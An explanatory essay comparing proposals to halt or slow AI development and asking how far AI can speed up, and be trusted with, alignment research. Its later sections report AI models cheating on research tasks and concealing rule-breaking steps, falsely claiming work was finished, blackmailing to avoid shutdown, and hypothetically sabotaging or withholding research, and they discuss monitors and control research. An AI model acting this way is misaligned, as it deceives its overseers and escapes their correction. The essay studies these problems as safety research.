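They could also continue to build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular jobs. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Self-driving vehicles and medical technology could get exemptions from the 10^24 limit, under supervision. The test is whether the work advances general abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Officials would have to decide this, and some cases would be difficult because a better method for training a drug-discovery model might work just as well on a general one.

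People could keep using existing models only if those models can't do much of the work of building better ones. The authors thought this was true in August 2025. AI now does most of the programming at the large companies, so it is less clear today. If existing models could contribute substantially to banned research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as which models they train. The authors expected this problem to grow the longer governments waited. They say that controlling how models are used would take more invasive measures, and that it is unclear how well monitoring would work.

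### Why the authors would prepare for decades

The draft agreement sets no end date. Its authors want to prepare for a halt of decades mainly because alignment is probably hard and nobody knows how hard. They point out that companies have not even managed to stop current models from lying to users or obeying cleverly worded requests for forbidden material, which ought to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If alignment turned out to be easy, leaders could end a long agreement early. Extending a short one at the last minute would be much harder, because companies would be ready to resume training.

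They also don't trust AI to shorten the work enough. The first AIs capable of doing alignment research might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They grant that using AI this way might succeed if companies were far more careful than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

Some of their reasons would apply even if alignment were easy. They think governments would want at least several years to give societies the time they need to deal with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI, and the power that superintelligence could give to whoever controlled it. Their proposed conditions for lifting the halt include a long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work.

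They also concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, though it might not be enough. So a government that doubted it could hold an agreement together for thirty years could still have good reason to sign one. But they do not estimate how much the first five years would reduce the risk, or how much each later decade would.

### The costs the authors accept

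The proposal says at the outset that people would have to do without whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought. Narrow AI could provide some of them, but nobody knows how many. A more severe plan would have governments destroy all AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The proposal rejects this option on the grounds that governments can track chips well enough and that people should keep the benefits of existing AI.

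Another drawback is the risk of authoritarian misuse. The agreement would concentrate chips in monitored places and have governments track what researchers do, and a government could abuse both powers. The authors reply that the race is more dangerous in this respect, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They also think that narrow legal powers and shared international control would limit the abuse. But they compare the agreement with the race, which does not settle whether the agreement would be worse than *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal in AI 2040. Plan A would make all AI research public, so outsiders could see more of what governments and companies were doing, although it also needs a good deal of monitoring.

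The United States would lose its lead in AI, which was small when the paper was written. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. The draft therefore allows inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, which some members might see as unfair.

The agreement would also hurt the AI industry and the financial markets. Scher compares it with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. The comparison is loose because it sets a yearly market against a company's total value, but it suggests that far more money would be at stake and that investors might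 resist strongly.

### Variants: postponing superintelligence or giving it up

Plan S would begin in much the same way. The two governments would place auditors in each other's projects, track advanced chips, and stop both new training and research on better methods. Existing AIs would keep running, and the AI Futures Project expects progress to slow at least tenfold. This opening is attractive mainly because it is simple. Officials would not have to keep judging whether the next AI was safe to build, as they would under Plan A, so they would have fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

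The larger difference from MIRI's proposal is that after at least three to five years, the halt gives way to a slow rise in capabilities. Officials would then need to make the careful judgements that the halt had spared them, and the plan might come to look like Plan A with a later start. The plan postpones superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, would want people to build it eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, even if the agreement were very unlikely to fail, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

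ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* begins with a 20-year phase based on laws and institutions in individual countries. A second phase adds international institutions to keep rivalry between countries or a rogue developer from undoing the first. MIRI would worry about that order, since a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, but national laws could at least come into force before a treaty was ready.

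The third phase is about flourishing. The plan postpones superintelligence for at least two decades, and its long-term aim is powerful AI that people control, which leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, discussed the plan in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which covered the benefits of narrow AI, the case against AI that improves itself, and the need for a science of intelligence.

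Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closest to giving up superintelligence. He wants to "close the gates" both to it and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across all kinds of thinking. His limit is therefore well below Plan A's. He is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers would instead build what he calls Tool AI, systems that people use and control.

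Aguirre would enforce this with a hard cap on the compute used to train a model and a limit on how fast AI systems can compute. Countries would need to verify both internationally. He admits in Keep The Future Human that some powerful and dangerous systems might still fit under the cap. He would therefore also make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. Executives could face personal liability, and in the worst cases criminal charges, for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Keep The Future Human lists exemptions for weaker AI and for models trained with at most a tenth of the compute the cap allows. Developers would then have a financial reason to make narrower tools.

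The caps have no expiry date, but Aguirre doesn't rule out superintelligence forever. According to the project's website, Keep The Future Human, people must not build the risky systems until they can guarantee the systems are secure. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he writes of choosing not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while". His plan therefore formally postpones superintelligence, but it sets no schedule for building it and designs the economy to do without it. If nobody ever produced the guarantee, the delay would in practice be permanent.

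The same could happen under the other plans. In *Against SURA*, an essay about whether AI companies should stop on their own, Alexander (2026) hopes for a global pause lasting decades and describes two uses for it. People could prepare for superintelligence, by working on alignment or on ways to make humans more intelligent, or they could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. A government could sign without choosing between these. But after twenty or thirty years, many people with the skills to restart development would have moved on to other work, and people who had grown up under the pause might see no reason to end it.

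## How much time AI researchers could save

How long a short slowdown must last depends on how much AI can speed up alignment research that would otherwise take decades. Faster AI shortens only some of that work, and the rest sets a minimum length however much AI is used.

### What determines the speed-up

The number of AI researchers matters most when a problem splits into independent parts. A thousand AIs can try a thousand training methods at once, while a small human team could try only a few. Extra researchers help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. The tens of billions of researcher-years in Plan A's scenario would therefore produce far less than tens of billions of years of progress.

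Speed shortens a chain of steps if the steps are thinking, reading or programming. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI, suggests that AIs about as capable as the best experts might work more than 30 times as fast as humans. Kokotajlo's figure of a hundred times is more optimistic. The quality of the researchers also matters, because it changes how much work there is. A researcher with good judgement skips experiments that a worse one would run, and a fast researcher with poor judgement may produce a lot of work that somebody else has to read and throw away.

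Experiments also need compute. Planning a training run faster doesn't shorten the run itself, and the AI researchers need chips to run on too. Redwood Research expects extra thinking, relative to extra compute, to help more in making AIs trustworthy than in making them more capable. If so, a shortage of chips would slow alignment research less than capabilities research.

That leaves the steps that people must take, one after another. They have to decide whether a result is convincing, which direction to pursue next, and whether to train a more capable model. They could hand some of these decisions to the AI, but only by trusting its work more.

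### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take 30 years at human pace, and that people must do or check 20% of the work in sequence. Their part would take six years. If AI did the other 24 years of work ten times faster, that part would take 2.4 years. The total would then be 8.4 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below six.

Suppose a project would take N years at human pace, people must do a share s of it in sequence, and AI does the rest k times faster. The total time is then N × (s + (1 − s)/k). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. The table shows the total time in years for a project that would take 30 years at human pace.

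| Share people must do or check | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15 |

In the middle row, making the AI another ten times faster saves about two years, while cutting people's share of the work from 20% to 5% saves four, even if the AI gets no faster. Better ways of checking work could therefore help the short plan more than faster AI researchers would.

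All the times in the middle row are longer than the five years that Plan A's scenario spends at top-expert level. For 30 years of work to be finished in five, people could do at most about 7% of it if AI works ten times faster than they do, or 16% if AI works a hundred times faster. A company with a few months' lead has hardly any spare time, but Plan A has some because alignment research would begin before the hold and governments could extend the hold.

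The share could change. AIs could organise the evidence so that people could check it faster, or find a proof that a simple program could verify. They could also make the problem worse by producing results faster than anyone could understand them, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect. The formula also assumes that AIs would follow the same route as people, only faster. They might find a shorter one, or spend years on a promising approach that turned out to be useless.

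### How much work there might be

Nobody knows whether 30 years is close to right. One of Plan A's authors has suggested it might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed to solve alignment well enough to avoid the worst losses of control. He thinks enough smart, fast AIs could do it drastically sooner. He gives no derivation, and it is hard to see how anyone could give one, since nobody can list the remaining problems.

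Taken at face value, his estimate means the AIs would have to do a great deal. Suppose the work would take 300 years at human pace, and AIs' combined speed and numbers make everything that people don't have to do a hundred times faster. To finish in five years, people could spend only about two years on their own steps, less than 1% of the 300. If the work would take 1,000 years, the AIs' part alone would last about ten, even if nobody checked anything.

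But a large estimate doesn't help the long plan either. If alignment needs 300 years of human-speed progress, a 30-year halt would complete a tenth of that work unless people found another way to speed it up. A large estimate favors the short plan if AI can do most of the work, and is bad for both plans if it can't.

The best-known argument for a very large speed-up concerns technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written in March 2025, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the world's human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. At the time, developers were using about 4.5 times as much compute for training each year, and needed only about a third as much as the year before for the same performance. Improvements made after the main training run added perhaps another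 factor of three. AI currently contributes little compared with people, so its growth hardly affects the total. Once its contribution rivals theirs, the total would grow at something like AI's rate, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would be enough to produce a century's technological progress in less than ten years.

They expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Alignment looks more like computer science, so some of these gains carry over. Alignment researchers can copy the system they are studying, change it and run it again the same afternoon, at least if the model is small.

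The weaker part of the comparison is that technological progress is a total over many fields, so computing and medicine can more than make up for a stall in particle physics. Progress in other fields can't make up for a delay in alignment, because people have to wait for every necessary step in alignment research, including the slowest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect human decisions to stay slow while research speeds up, and under Plan A those decisions determine when each more capable AI gets built. It is also harder to tell whether an alignment method works than whether a new drug or engine does, because alignment failures can be hidden.

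Their figure is also more demanding than it sounds, because doing a century's work in a decade requires the whole process, including the human steps, to go ten times faster. The AI in the worked example was ten times faster at its own part, but the whole project went only about 3.6 times faster. An overall tenfold speed-up would reduce 30 years to three and 300 years to 30, which is still three times as long as Plan A's delay.

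### What companies have measured so far

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

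By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. This did not necessarily make research four times as fast, because people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as they do in the worked example.

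Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at how often agents finish without any such help. OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers had given to agents by how long each would have taken a person, and estimated how many the agents completed unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

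| Type of task | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

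These are real tasks from working researchers, so they are more informative than an artificial test. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. The success rate would rise even with the same AI if researchers learned to delegate the tasks it was good at, but the figures would understate the improvement if they started delegating harder tasks.

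The November report also shows that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September. OpenAI treats the figure as a rough guide to where people put their effort, and attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the increase shouldn't be read as a speed-up in alignment research.

AI that completes tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research. Anthropic found that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader commenting on Kwa's note considered a case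 in which coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing could speed up or replace the other half. Even instant coding could then only double output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that the limit is less strict than this or that much of the extra code isn't worth much.

METR has since tried to measure the speed of progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed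 that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A twofold speed-up is far short of tenfold, but it may grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. All of these figures concern making AI more capable, which is a problem for the short plan. Even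 if alignment research also went twice as fast, 30 years of it would still take 15.

### Measurements of safety research

A few experiments have tested AI on alignment research. In one from earlier in 2026, Anthropic used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if the stronger model reached its full ability. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, working largely on their own, reached 0.97 after five more days. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. But according to The Decoder, the improvement disappeared in production.

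A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw its score and tried again. A separate evaluator kept the test questions hidden and rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

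The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest share for flattery and the highest for exploiting loopholes in a task. They also worked on a test that the AIs had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On average, the AIs overtook the best human idea after six hours. The AIs cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. Starting the AIs off with a human idea did not improve their results.

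This is good evidence that AI can already speed up one kind of alignment research, but the study can't show by how much, because the people submitted a single idea and never saw how it performed, while the AIs made dozens of attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, AIs search for methods that pass them, and people refine the best ones. They deliberately left out problems whose results are hard to judge, such as supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. They also excluded the 2.4% of runs in which a monitor caught the AI cheating.

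The division of labour leaves people with work that AI does badly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, updates METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving quickly at work with answers that a computer can check. In terms of the worked example, AI is already very fast at searching for methods that pass a test, but people must still design the right test.

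Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, describes this bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which matter. In March he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives a more hopeful view. The researcher, whose own work is fairly conceptual, had found AI agents much more useful over the previous six months. He expected larger gains for most safety research, which involves more experiments than his.

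AI might still speed up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The paper is based on about a week of work and asks readers to take the result lightly. If it is right, safety research's later speedup would matter most in a plan like the slowdown in *AI 2027*, where a rival keeps improving its AI in the meantime. Under Plan A, the two governments could keep the ceiling on capabilities in place until alignment caught up.

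### Stronger AI or more time

Plan A also claims that a year spent with more capable AI can be worth several years spent with weaker AI, partly because stronger AI is a better research assistant. Stronger AI is also more useful to study, since some faults may appear only in AI that can plan well or tell when people are testing it. To show how little may carry over from earlier systems, one co-author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers might have spent years making older systems safe, then thrown out most of the results when the transformer arrived.

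Suppose today's AI doubles the speed of alignment research, and top-expert-level AI makes it four times as fast. A year with the stronger AI is then worth two with the weaker. If only half of what people learn from weaker AI still applies later, that year is worth four, and five years with top-expert-level AI would achieve as much as 20 with today's. These multipliers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects an agreement to last ten years might want to spend five of them with much more dangerous AI.

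Like Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, Redwood Research's essay favours stopping capability gains close to the lowest level at which AI could take over the research, partly because going further would probably make it harder to get trustworthy work on questions nobody can easily check. Findings from AI at the level of top experts might not carry over to superintelligence.

The claim also depends on how much of the research people must still do. If their part would take up half the total time without AI, no AI could more than double the overall speed. If a weaker AI had already nearly doubled it, AI at the level of top experts would save little more time, and the case for building it would depend on what people could learn by studying it.

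## Whether alignment research done by AI can be trusted

Faster alignment research helps only if its results are right. The plan for a short slowdown looks circular because it relies on AI to solve alignment before anyone knows whether that AI is aligned. Being able to tell would already mean having solved a good part of the problem. Until people can, they are depending on an AI whose aims and judgement they don't know.

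People could come to trust alignment research done by AI by checking the work itself, which makes it less important who did it, or by finding good reasons to trust the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), observes that most real checking mixes the two. A detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent is also assuming that the suspect couldn't have invented such a good story. A superintelligence could invent one, so the same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

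Carlsmith also argues that the AI doing the research only needs to match the best human experts at alignment research and be safe enough to use. Making such an AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, since anyone who could align a superintelligence could also make this AI, and it may be much easier. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a similar case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). On this view, using AI for alignment research avoids circularity if it can start with a modest kind of alignment that is good enough for a human-level researcher.

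### Too weak or too dangerous

MIRI doubts that people can safely start using AI for alignment research, since early AIs may be too weak to do it and stronger ones too dangerous to create. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the early AIs would also have to be either aligned or misaligned in a way that still let people get useful work out of them. MIRI thinks both are unlikely on their face and that it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either.

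The short plan can work only if, at some level of capability, AI can do the research and people can still use it safely. Carlsmith thinks that for at least a while before any loss of control, somebody will probably have AIs that are capable enough. An AI that could take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as top experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. But this doesn't show that people could get the work out of these AIs safely, or that expert-level work would be enough.

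The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen doubts that using AIs to do alignment research will work. In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), he compares alignment to an excavation where enough workers with shovels can clear the sand, but more of the same workers won't help if there is bedrock underneath. He expects that there is bedrock, and that AIs might make steady progress on understanding small parts of a neural network while nobody learned how to guarantee that an AI would accept correction. Carlsmith grants that no amount of expert-level research may be enough, but thinks automated research would still be useful because it could produce evidence of this.

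Lermen adds that AI would have to improve slowly enough to leave time for the work, and become good at alignment research before it greatly sped up capabilities research. The plan would also require companies to use the time for safety and no one else to build a dangerous AI in the meantime. A commenter who shared his conclusion replied that critics should consider a stronger version of the plan, in which a company or government is making a serious effort and has some time to spare. Plan A is such a version, at least as written, because the two governments would control how fast capabilities rose. But a deal can't determine what the AI researchers should work on or whether their work is any good.

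The same commenter thought the effort of checking was the best argument against the plan. Experts would have to separate good research from research that merely looks good, first to train the AI and then to use its results. The commenter guessed that the AI was unlikely to speed up research overall by more than three times, and could slow it down if mistakes got through. If people had to do or check a third of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to three times. Another reader answered that better tools for spotting mistakes could make checking much faster.

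### Sabotage

An AI with hidden aims could put errors into its research or hold back its best work. Agent-4 does both in *AI 2027*. Carlsmith compares checking an AI's research to checking an employee's code, where a manager may catch accidental bugs but miss the ones the employee is trying to hide. Even a reviewer who could always tell good research from bad wouldn't know about good research the AI had held back.

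This kind of scheming might not arise in AIs at the level of top experts, or people might detect and prevent it. Otherwise, people could still try to get useful research out of AIs that were working against them. Carlsmith calls that option quite scary, and it would depend heavily on people being able to judge the research on its merits.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes catching faults by testing each model in about half a dozen largely independent ways, including examining its internal workings and monitoring it after release. If any test gave a warning, developers would look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again. The essay predicts that no AI of roughly human level could get past all the tests at once, but doesn't guarantee it. Each round also slightly favours models whose faults the tests can't detect. Developers might safely repeat the process thousands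 of times if their tests were excellent, but even a handful of rounds could be too many if they had only two or three tests and bad luck.

Leike's account of 2025 gives this approach some support. Early that year, new models deceived people and cheated so often that he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. By November, Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the result, rated its newest model much better aligned. Fairly simple changes in training had essentially eliminated one fault that had led models to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The improvement does not seem to come only from models learning to recognise the audits. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made one model more aware of being tested, the model became less misaligned as well as less aware.

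Leike calls the audits very imperfect and says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Anthropic likewise expects its approach to become unreliable once AI can reason substantially better than people.

### Honest work that is wrong but persuasive

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks sabotage gets too much attention. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he predicts disaster is more likely to begin with "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his story, a company asks its first really useful AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI isn't plotting anything, but it gives a plausible wrong answer. Nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence, and the company believes it.

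As a safeguard, the staff might ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal. Wentworth expects this to produce reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, because an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier to find than a real solution. An AI might also flatter the staff by agreeing that their favourite idea will work.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that this was a reasonable account of the limits of control research, which tries to keep misaligned AIs from doing harm. He still thought that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research deserved a substantial share of the field's effort, and he also wanted work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming. About eight months later, Wentworth answered that neither of them had argued about their real disagreement, which was how likely scheming is compared with other problems.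 Shlegeris defends control research well, but he doesn't show that people would recognise slop.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain in more detail how honest errors could survive review. They assume throughout that the AIs doing the research are not scheming. Before training or using a more capable AI, people would have to combine all the research into one estimate of how likely that AI is to be scheming. They can't measure this directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous AI a real chance to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far those results apply to the more capable AI.

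They also have to judge how independent the results are, because a mistake there can greatly change the conclusion even if each study is sound on its own terms. Suppose an AI has an even chance of scheming, and a study always gives a reassuring result if the AI isn't scheming but does so only half the time if it is. Ten independent reassuring studies would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another thousand studies based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

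People make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI might make them harder to find. Training an AI to produce work that people approve of tends to remove only the errors they notice. The AI may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't look for them. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they can produce far more work than anyone has time to read. The institute's researchers also cite company figures for models from the first half of 2026. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those false claims are easy to catch because the tasks were known to be impossible, but nobody has a list of which alignment problems are impossible.

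In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Alignment researchers can correct many of their mistakes in the same way, but they could not correct a mistake that was exposed only by the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

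Leike has the best answer to all this. He argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does because alignment research is their own field. If the AI had poor judgement about which ideas were promising, developers could let it try many, pick out the interesting findings and have it replicate them several times. But he also reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on training AI for difficult tasks without clear answers, made little progress and doesn't really know why. A commenter on his essay pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. A single model may make the same mistake each time it replicates a finding.

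Plan A would help with this by having many companies in at least two countries publish their methods and examine one another's work. It's unclear how independent their AIs would be, since companies train them in similar ways on much of the same data.

### Methods that stop working on smarter AI

Alignment research could be honest and correct about every AI tested, and still fail on a superintelligence. Wentworth expects this because alignment methods often stop working after fairly small changes in how AI is built. His example is reading an AI's written reasoning, which works while the reasoning is short. If a future AI's reasoning were as long as the records of a whole society, nobody could read more than a tiny part, and summarizing it would be a research project in itself. Even the parts people read might not reveal much, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and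 have quite different effects.

Evidence from existing AI is mixed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude far outperformed two human researchers at using a weak model to train a stronger one. The AIs' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, though they had developed it on neither. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team also tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it didn't adapt the method well enough.

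Chen and colleagues, who had AIs repair ten known faults in small models, did better. The repair methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the AIs worked to improve a single test score, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the researchers used three to five tests for each fault. Nobody knows how a 4.7-fold difference in size compares with the difference between a top-expert-level AI and a superintelligence, which may also work differently.

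Supporters of the short plan would have each generation of AI help align one that is only slightly more capable, so that people get new evidence at each step. Redwood Research hopes that there is a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation would leave the next with fewer faults. The Redwood essay's author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how hard it would be to reach. He thinks that, with a good start, such AIs would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the later risks, even with a lead of only about a month. This estimate leaves out the risk of getting the start wrong, which is what MIRI and Wentworth mostly worry about.

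Small steps also give people more chances to make a mistake. If each of ten steps independently had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten would go well would be about 60%. The true figure could be much higher if later generations of AI repaired earlier mistakes, or lower if the same false belief affected all ten steps.

### Which research people can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an AI's work without trusting that the AI is aligned. If it writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, people don't have to read the whole proof. They only have to make sure that the theorem it proved is the one they meant.

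There is no such check for the claim that a method will align a superintelligence. To prove it, somebody would have to state in mathematical terms what people intend, how training shapes an AI and what situations the AI will meet. A computer could then confirm every line of the proof, but the proof would still be useless if the statement left out something important. The more mathematical kind of AI in Plan A's best case would reduce this problem, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem described the AI they had built.

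Most research falls between these two cases. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, and the table follows his scheme, with formal proof in its own row.

| Kind of research | How people can check it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer or a mathematician verifies each step | Theorems about simplified models of AI |
| Improving a score | They see whether the number goes up on tests the AI has not seen | Reducing measured rates of deception, flattery or cheating |
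| Experiments | They repeat the experiment and test the explanation's predictions | Studying an AI's internal workings; finding out which kinds of training cause a fault |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out how an AI might become dangerous; judging whether a safety case is convincing |

People have a good record of judging experiments but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and forecasting, where they disagree for a long time and can't look up the answer. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, where researchers also have unusually good access to what they are studying. Leike adds that Anthropic can already measure several things, including how well weak models train strong ones, how aligned the models it sells are, and how strong its controls are.

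Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence will also require much conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher mostly by experiment. They could then use it to get better at judging the conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to rediscover them. Or they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI's help. In both cases somebody already knows the right answer, so people can measure whether the AI helps.

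If he is right, much of the checkable research could be done under Plan A while capabilities were still rising, and much of the uncheckable research could be left until capabilities were held at top-expert level. That order is sensible and gives the hardest judgements the most time. A company with a few months' lead would have to make those judgements almost immediately.

There are two objections to this division. One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion. The reader added that companies can recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, and concluded that alignment might be harder to automate however much effort people put in. Bowkis and colleagues add that even checkable work involves many small judgements.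 For example, an AI that searches another AI for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A high score on its tests doesn't rule out dangers that nobody wrote a test for.

### How AI researchers behave in experiments

AI agents working as researchers have cheated in both of Anthropic's experiments. Wen and colleagues wanted their agents to make good use of a weak model's answers. On mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on programming questions they found a pattern in which AI wrote which solution. These shortcuts let them score well without doing what the experiment was meant to test. Wen and colleagues based their main result on a third set of questions that was harder to exploit. Limiting how many answers the agents could submit stopped the cheating only when the cap was very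 strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

Chen and colleagues set stricter rules. Before each run, the AI had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected anything that used forbidden data. Even so, about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) involved cheating. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, imitating the test in the training data, or concealing a step that broke the rules.

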